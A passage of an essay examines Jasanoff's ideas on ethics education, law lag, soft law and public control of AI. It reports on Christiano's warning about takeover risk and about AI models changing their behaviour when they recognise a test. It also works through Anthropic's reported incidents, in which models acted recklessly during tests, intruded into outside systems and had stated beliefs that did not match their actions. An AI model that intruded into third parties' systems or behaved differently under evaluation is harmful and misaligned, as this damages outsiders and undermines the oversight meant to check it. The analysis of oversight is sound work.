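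That is too late if nobody can recover from the first disaster, so Christiano wants to slow down now. He said in Toronto that the world may already be at the point where "our brakes are not good enough", and that developers should stop training larger models until they have a way to slow down later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in the interview with Patel he also called on companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He admitted that this view is not widely held, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, although he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Toronto he also warned that AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit it. If so, Wattenberg's instruments may give false readings when a driver most needs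 them.

### The case against ethics as an add-on

Murphy called Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard program that puts philosophers into computer science courses, a "bright point". Wattenberg, who takes part in it, said that many courses now include an ethics module. Jasanoff responded by recalling a discussion of nanotechnology she had attended years earlier, where people were planning a "nanoethics" modelled on bioethics. A sceptic asked whether anybody knew of a single case in which anyone in bioethics had told researchers to stop, and "there was dead silence in the room".

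She thinks the trouble lies in the format. For more than thirty years, much of bioethics has been principle-based, meaning that a committee applies a short list of general principles to each case, usually respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Jasanoff said that turning ethics into modules and principles ends up "standardizing the moral faculties". People learn to check proposals against the list and tend not to raise questions outside it. For example, a committee reviewing a trial of a new embryo test could establish that the parents consented and the test is safe, then approve the trial without discussing how society might treat disabled people once most parents use such tests. Jasanoff said "the philosophy department is not the right place to start" on the question of how far to intervene in human reproduction.

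Jasanoff wants people to decide what a good society needs before they ask where a technology helps and where it hurts. When ethics is an add-on, people start with what the technology can do and then try to imagine the problems. Her approach leaves open the possibility that nobody should build the technology. If ethicists arrive only when a product is finished, its makers have already spent their money and have good reason to want a list of manageable problems.

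Laine Perfas then asked about regulation and oversight "beyond just ethics". Jasanoff rejected the distinction. "Regulation is a profoundly ethical act," she said, because it expresses a population's collective values about where to go and where not to go. For example, a limit on a factory's emissions determines how much illness its neighbours must put up with in return for its products, whether or not the regulator thinks of this as a moral decision. It is harder to show that the values are the population's, since a company that lobbies well can write its own preferences into a rule. Jasanoff herself went on to ask whose preferences get picked up once venture capital is involved.

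The nanotechnology story is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the silence shows only that nobody in the room could remember an example. Carlsmith's impression is that humanity avoids cloning people, and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. The 14-day rule is a clearer counterexample. In 1984 a British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days, about when the first trace of a body plan appears. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and other countries adopted similar ones.

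Here a bioethical rule did set a limit on research, and scientists obeyed it, which answers the sceptic at the nanotechnology meeting. But the rule hardly restricted them at first, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for fourteen days. Two teams came close in 2016, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took the limit off its list of prohibited research, although its guidelines could not override British law. The way Britain arrived at the rule supports Jasanoff's view of regulation, because ethical principles alone could not determine that the limit should be fourteen days. The committee, which included doctors, lawyers and lay people as well as its philosopher, had to find a limit that the public would trust, and elected legislators then voted on it.

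### Testing the ethics modules

The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded Embedded EthiCS in 2017. Its modules are typically single lectures in semester-long courses. Harvard's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025) describes several, including one on whether a company may booby-trap its own data to destroy an attacker's computer. Matthew Kopec, the program's director, says students discover that their classmates hold different values and learn to defend their own, which does not sound like standardised moral judgement.

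The charge that such ethics is an add-on fits much better. One module used a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a self-driving car dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet, to discuss how engineers should design for unavoidable collisions. That question is useful, but it takes the self-driving car as given. A discussion along Jasanoff's lines would start with how people in a city should get around. Kopec recommends modules partly because a university can add them quickly, without hiring staff or waiting for approval of new courses. This also explains why modules have spread while more ambitious plans have not.

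Evaluations of the modules have been mostly favourable. In the pilot surveys that *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports, more than 80 percent of students in every course found the sessions interesting. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec et al., 2022) reports positive results at Northeastern University. Horton and colleagues compared students who had the modules with a control group. According to *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, 842 students took part, and those who had the modules afterwards scored 32.4 on average for interest and confidence in dealing with ethical issues, against 28.2 for the rest. The two groups had started with similar scores. So the modules probably make students more interested and more confident. But confident students may still build whatever their managers ask for, and Simmons has said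 that the real test will be what Harvard's graduates do in industry.

Lattman, a student journalist, found a less enthusiastic audience in *What’s Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a Harvard Crimson article of April 2023. She counted around 50 students at a module for a course of nearly 200. One student called most of the sessions he had attended "funny-bad", and another said that the right answer was usually obvious in advance, though others had enjoyed theirs. Most tellingly, Lattman had learned that an engineer can be responsible for the harm an algorithm does, but she still did not know whether to refuse, protest or resign if a manager at Facebook told her to write such an algorithm.

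Moral reasoning cannot give a junior engineer the power to refuse, but a law or a union contract might. Jasanoff's insistence on regulation is most persuasive here. She said on the podcast that universities should produce knowledge and also citizens who keep "a spirit of skepticism, a spirit of modesty" when they go into industry or the military. She has less to offer teachers, because she did not say how a computer science department could teach this, though an hour with a philosopher seems a reasonable place to begin.

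### Who gains and who loses

Murphy said that she worked at "a much lower level" than this. When her algorithms send suggestions to people who are struggling with an illness, her team watches for signs that the suggestions are overburdening them, and puts the patient before the research. Jasanoff replied that this was not low-level at all and compared it to the Hippocratic Oath, but she also called it "linear". In the case of obesity, an algorithm can nudge a patient towards healthier food, and a society can also discuss "how Lunchables get into the lunchbox" (Lunchables are packaged meals of crackers, cheese and processed meat, sold mainly for children). The nudge is meant to change the patient's choices, while the wider discussion would include the manufacturer, the advertising and the parents who have no time to cook. Murphy's team would not learn about these by monitoring patients.

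Murphy agreed that strong financial incentives push research in certain directions and are hard to fight. There is still a good case for her work, since she can help a patient this month but has no power over food companies, and Jasanoff did not ask her to stop. The criticism applies more to whoever decides what to fund, because an investor can sell a nudging app but not a better school lunch policy.

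Wattenberg thought that AI might reduce some inequalities. He cited a recent study in which people came up with business ideas with ChatGPT's help. The less skilled improved a great deal and the most skilled hardly at all. Jasanoff asked what would follow if this meant that ChatGPT could replace the less skilled. She said that machine looms had displaced workers at the lower end, and that hand-woven silk is now a luxury for the very rich.

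The study cannot settle their disagreement, because it measured the quality of ideas, not who kept a job. If a firm finds that six junior analysts with ChatGPT can do the work of ten and lets the other four go, a test of the remaining six will show that they all improved, but it won't include the four who lost their jobs. Whether the six earn more depends on their bargaining power. But Jasanoff went too far when she said that after hundreds of years of technological change the problems of inequality are "if anything" worse. She didn't say how she was measuring inequality, and the answer depends heavily on the measure. Wattenberg thought that greater inequality was a serious danger but not inevitable, and that people should work hard to prevent it.

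At the end, Wattenberg advised listeners to try the chatbots themselves. Jasanoff agreed, provided they kept asking who designed and owns the system, whether anyone is recording what they type, and what happens to those data. Above all, she wanted them to ask who will receive the technology's promised benefits and who might lose something because of it.

Her last question is useful even for the hopeful cases. Murphy was excited about hospitals that use AI to predict which patients are likely to be readmitted, so that they can give those patients more help. That help is scarce, so patients the program does not flag will get less of it. If the program learns from past readmissions, it may miss people who were just as ill but could not get back to the hospital. A doctor who knew the neighbourhood might notice them. The questions about ownership and data are different, because users cannot answer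 them by experimenting with a chatbot. Only the company has the answers, and someone would have to make it disclose them.

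## Law, expertise and public control: lectures and interviews of 2025 and 2026

A legislature or a court can make a company disclose such things. In the Clarendon Law Lectures, which she gave at Oxford on 18, 19 and 20 November 2025, Jasanoff argued against the usual objection that law is too slow, a belief she calls law lag. People who hold it say that technology changes every few months while legislators take years, so rules arrive after the product they were written for has fallen out of use. The University of Oxford's *The Clarendon Law Lecture Series* gives the year of the lectures as 2026, but this is a misprint, since the Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025) reported them in December 2025.

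### The Clarendon Law Lectures

In her abstracts for the University of Oxford's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, Jasanoff summarises the usual account, in which "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards". Scientists find out what is true, engineers build what is possible, and lawyers then work out how people should behave. She thinks this account is wrong, and she objects that in practice it entitles science and technology to regulate themselves. In an earlier interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, she said that whenever somebody proposes congressional action, scientists warn against "stifling innovation", which has become "code for saying leave us alone". Schmidt's 2023 case for leaving limits to the industry rested mainly on outsiders' ignorance. Law lag gives the industry a politer argument, since it can call legislators slow rather than ignorant.

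Her alternative applies co-production to the law. Lawyers and judges help, from an early stage, to make the world in which scientists and engineers work. One of their tools is deference, a judge's decision about how far to accept an expert's word. The American Philosophical Society's *A Constitution for the 21st Century*, which announces her Philadelphia lecture of 29 October 2026, mentions a recent case on deference, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, in its description of a panel on citizenship and public reason. In that 2024 case, which concerned fishing boats, the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The ruling also affects who will govern AI. If Congress told an agency to make sure that AI models are "reasonably safe" and a company sued, judges would decide for themselves what those words let the agency demand.

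Jasanoff argued in the second lecture that legal institutions absorb ideas about progress and then use them to justify deferring more, or less, to new technology. For example, governments grant patents, which give inventors about twenty years of exclusive rights, because they assume that more invention is good for the public. She questioned that assumption in a podcast with Chum Sdiq of Oxford's undergraduate law journal. According to the University of Oxford's *Science, Technology and the Law*, she found the political theories behind the protection of invention unsatisfactory for both science and society. She also told Sdiq that science and law are both "grand machines for producing types of authority", so scholars can study them in much the same way. The Oxford University Undergraduate Law Journal's *Oxford Undergraduate Law Podcast* lists AI and personhood among the conversation's other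 topics.

The law can also stretch or compress time, which helps decide who bears a technology's risks. In one of her examples, children who sue over climate change ask a court to give weight to harms that are decades away. An AI company that wants light rules until the technology has proved itself asks for roughly the reverse, which is to count the distant benefits now and deal with the harms when they come.

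The third lecture was about who counts as a subject in law and what that subject can demand. Many of the disputes came from the life sciences, but Jasanoff extended the question to the "digital sphere", where the law has to settle what in "human integrity" needs protection "against intrusion and extraction". The concern about intrusion is close to her 2022 worry about police searching a phone. Extraction seems to go further. A company that copies millions of people's public posts to train a model does not look into their private thoughts, but it takes something from them to build a product. Whether it wrongs them depends partly on whether the law treats a person's words as part of the person, as property or as raw material. The abstracts contain no answer to this question and no mention of AI by name.

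The Philadelphia lecture continued the constitutional theme of "Constitutions 2.0", and the society's announcement is gloomier than the Oxford abstracts. The society wrote that science and technology "have supplanted democracy in ordering our lives", though the wording may not be Jasanoff's. This can be true even if law shapes technology from the start, because judges, patent examiners and funding agencies can steer a technology for decades without voters ever discussing it. On this reading, AI is already subject to plenty of law, and the problem is that few people had a say in it.

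### Does regulation trail AI?

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thinks law does lag behind technology. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he describes a "pacing problem", in which a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people by statute. Fifteen years earlier, he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no law specific to it. In the meantime, he wants soft law, which includes guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts don't directly enforce. Their makers can experiment with them, drop the ones that fail and apply them across borders.

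Soft law can have some force. The top journals publish stem-cell research only if the researchers show that they followed agreed standards. Courts may hold a company liable for harm if it ignored a well-established code, and insurers may refuse to cover it. But of the 634 soft-law programs for AI that Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their promises. Marchant also expects difficulty when a guideline would cost companies money, for example by telling them not to use techniques that manipulate people.

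Nanotechnology is a weaker example than he thinks. Slowness might explain two or three years without a statute, but after fifteen years in which the US government funded a great deal of nanotechnology research, the absence of one looks more like a choice.

Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm make this argument about AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis that takes the phrase "law-lag narrative" from Jasanoff. They reject the picture of AI as a bolting horse because governments helped create the technology and set the conditions for its development. Since at least 2017, states have published strategies for getting AI into health care, farming and defence. Britain offered tax breaks, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a $140 million investment in seven new AI research institutes. Governments also chose their advisers, and at least 26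 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. That group produced a checklist that companies could use to assess themselves. Doezema and Frahm therefore see soft law as one way states have promoted AI. Marchant's own database gives them some support, since governments had set up more of his 634 programs than any other kind of body.

The EU's AI Act is a harder case for Doezema and Frahm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use and put heavier duties on those used in areas such as employment and law enforcement. It left out general-purpose models, which have no single use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, members of the European Parliament admitted in April 2023 that progress had been "faster and more unpredictable" than policymakers had anticipated. Doezema and Frahm answer that lobbying had helped to keep general-purpose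 models out, and that the Commission wanted the Act to make people confident about using AI. They are probably right on both counts, but legislators can favour an industry and still fail to foresee its next product, and the draft did not fit ChatGPT, the most important AI product of the year.

So rules for particular systems do come after the systems themselves, sometimes by years. That doesn't mean developers should write the rules, and Marchant agrees, since he calls self-regulation only one part of soft law. He and Jasanoff differ more over what to do this year. If regulation is an ethical act, as she said in 2024, then so is writing a voluntary code, and usually fewer people take part in that. But a government that waits for a full public debate may have no rules when the next model comes out, and Jasanoff's abstracts don't propose what to do in the meantime.

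### Access, influence and the seven questions

Public debate also needs more than a well-informed public. In *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, an August 2026 Harvard Magazine interview with Olivia Farrar, Jasanoff said it would be a mistake to think that "access alone translates into influence". Intellectual property rights close off many areas of knowledge, and platforms sort people into groups that never encounter a wider range of opinion. People outside the established networks rarely shape decisions, however much they have read. She called for "robust controls on the power to inform citizens" and for procedures that let citizens assert control.

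Controls would be riskier than she acknowledges, because somebody would have to run them. In the same interview she described a worry that explicit political agendas, rather than criteria vetted by scientists, now drive science. A government with such an agenda should not decide what citizens hear. Rules on platform ownership or disclosure would be safer than rules on content, but she did not say which she had in mind.

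Farrar asked about the speed of AI and gene editing. Jasanoff replied that it is "never too late" to think about where a technology is going, and that there seems to be no time partly because societies have put innovation ahead of the greater good. She said people need to understand that technologies constrain them as well as serve them, not only through surveillance but also by changing what people think they can or should accomplish. For example, nobody forbids a student to write her own essays, but if she has always had a chatbot to draft them, she may never find out whether she likes writing.

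How much of a decision experts should keep depends, for Jasanoff, on the subject. If physicists discover a new subatomic particle, the public may be satisfied once a close-knit group of them has asked its own questions and accepted the answers. With infectious diseases, people may want more lay involvement, longer deliberation and more openness. To place a case between "an experts-only process and a wide-open citizen referendum", she proposes asking:

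1. who chose the questions that the experts answer;
2. which people present themselves as experts;
3. what gives them their authority;
4. what evidence they rely on;
5. who oversees or criticises their work;
6. how people with opposing views can make themselves heard;
7. how the parties settle their disagreements.

The list resembles the one she used in her Holberg Lecture to examine disputed facts. Here, though, it is supposed to help determine how widely to open a decision, which is roughly what Collins and Evans had said her field could not do.

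### A worked example: Anthropic's incidents

Jasanoff did not apply all seven questions to a single case in the interview, so the following illustration is not hers. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, its first account of how its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident.

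Anthropic posed the questions itself. It began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, and in September it mainly asked whether the models had behaved badly and why, which a developer should ask. The owner of an affected system might first ask why the company was running tests that could reach her computers, or who would pay for the repairs. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July had noticed the intrusion, so they could not have asked these questions at the time.

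Anthropic's researchers and its partner Irregular claimed expertise. The July incidents had happened in Irregular's test environment, and Irregular was also conducting its own investigation. No public body had appointed either group. Their authority came from their technical knowledge and from the fact that Anthropic had trained the models and held the transcripts.

Anthropic changed its reading of the extensive evidence about the incidents. In July it called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model) than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the model's own conduct was not the main problem. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. By September its researchers had re-run the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos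 5, stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and it now found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The company thinks these rates are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

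Asking about oversight reveals the most. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Before the investigation began, assembling transcripts for METR led Anthropic to find a set that its first search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found nothing else as serious, but the company was relying on its own model to check its models' conduct.

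The terms of a review also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a different Anthropic document for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from the company's internal report and expected different terms in future. That same month Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported on METR's new access and the questions it raised about independent oversight. A reviewer who works almost like an employee sees more, but may also find it harder to criticize the company. Jasanoff's question helps identify this problem but cannot settle how closely a reviewer should work with the company.

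Critics can analyse the Mythos 5 transcript themselves because Anthropic released it. For the other incidents they must rely on the company, and on METR once it reports. Anthropic said in July that it was withholding further transcripts to protect the organisations involved. A contract with a reviewer also cannot settle a disagreement. If METR concluded that Anthropic was still judging its model too leniently, the public would have two expert opinions and nobody to judge between them.

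The European Commission might become that judge. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises providers of general-purpose models and may request information from them about those models. In such an inquiry, a public body would ask the questions under authority granted by legislation. It would still need experts who can read the evidence, and the affected companies and the public would not necessarily get a hearing. The Act also exempts research and testing that developers carry out before a model reaches the market, and a company might argue that the exemption covers tests like these. If that argument succeeded, the law's lag behind technology would be a poor explanation, because legislators considered research and chose to exempt it, which is the kind of deference Jasanoff discussed at Oxford.

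Many countries passed laws against breaking into computers decades ago. These laws are also relevant, but they generally punish only people who meant to break in, and there is no sign that anybody at Anthropic meant to. A prosecutor would have to determine which, if any, of a model, a company and a contractor was responsible, which is the problem discussed in the third lecture.

The seven answers do not settle who should be in charge, but they help separate the issues in the case. The question of whether Mythos 5's stated belief matched anything inside it resembles the one about the subatomic particle, because few people can investigate it. Even Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence. The question of whether a company may run tests that could reach a stranger's computer, and what it owes her if they do, is more like the case of infectious disease,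 because people who never agreed to the risk have to bear it. The seven questions leave open how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic considers such tests a critical step in releasing models safely, and a public that banned them might end up with more dangerous models.

### The town hall and Humans First

In autumn 2025 Jasanoff moderated the discussion after "Who Elected Big Tech?", a lecture by the political scientist Allison Stanger on companies that hold political control without the usual constitutional accountability. Jasanoff's Harvard STS Program also invited students to a town hall on AI and democracy on 11 March 2026. In its unsigned announcement, *The Future Must Be Human*, the program asked why people accept AI companies' projections as inevitable and how "a handful of billionaires in Silicon Valley" came to define progress. It hoped to find ways to build enough political power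 for citizens to control how companies develop AI, much the same aim as at the 2023 conference. The announcement lists no speakers and no role for Jasanoff.

In 2023 de Blasio had complained that there was no activist movement on AI. The program now presented its town hall as part of such a movement, Humans First, which promises to give ordinary Americans the control over AI now held by the companies it calls "Big AI". Humans First was holding town halls from Palm Beach to Portland that month. Spitfire News reported on the one in New York, where more than fifty people met in a church. An engineering student was worried about entry-level jobs, and a therapist about patients who take their dilemmas to chatbots that flatter them.

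The organisers come from both left and right. Joe Allen was a correspondent on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, Amy Kremer co-founded Women for Trump, and Alexander McCoy, who directs the left coalition, spoke of "weird bedfellows". Such an alliance can reach voters whom a Harvard program cannot, but it may split when somebody has to draft a law. Humans First supports a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission for a companion chatbot account. Opponents object to age checks and digital IDs, which could require adults to upload identity documents too. At the New York meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they were concerned about mass surveillance.

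The word "grassroots" also needs qualification, because an organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety originally incubated the group, which has since become independent. The same center published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and some speakers in New York suggested that AI could kill everyone. Her program is now allied with people whose main fear she had criticised as vague. This need not be inconsistent, since the two sides can want public control of the companies for different reasons.

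Some of the group's methods are better than others when judged by Jasanoff's distinction between access and influence. In New York, people could write down their worries, and Humans First promised to deliver them to politicians in Washington on 25 March. A politician can accept the letters and do nothing. The group also asks candidates to pledge to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors, which at least requires them to give up money. But the pledge binds only the politicians who sign it, so the companies can still spend on their own. They were already putting millions into defeating Alex Bores, a candidate in that same New York district who wanted to regulate them.
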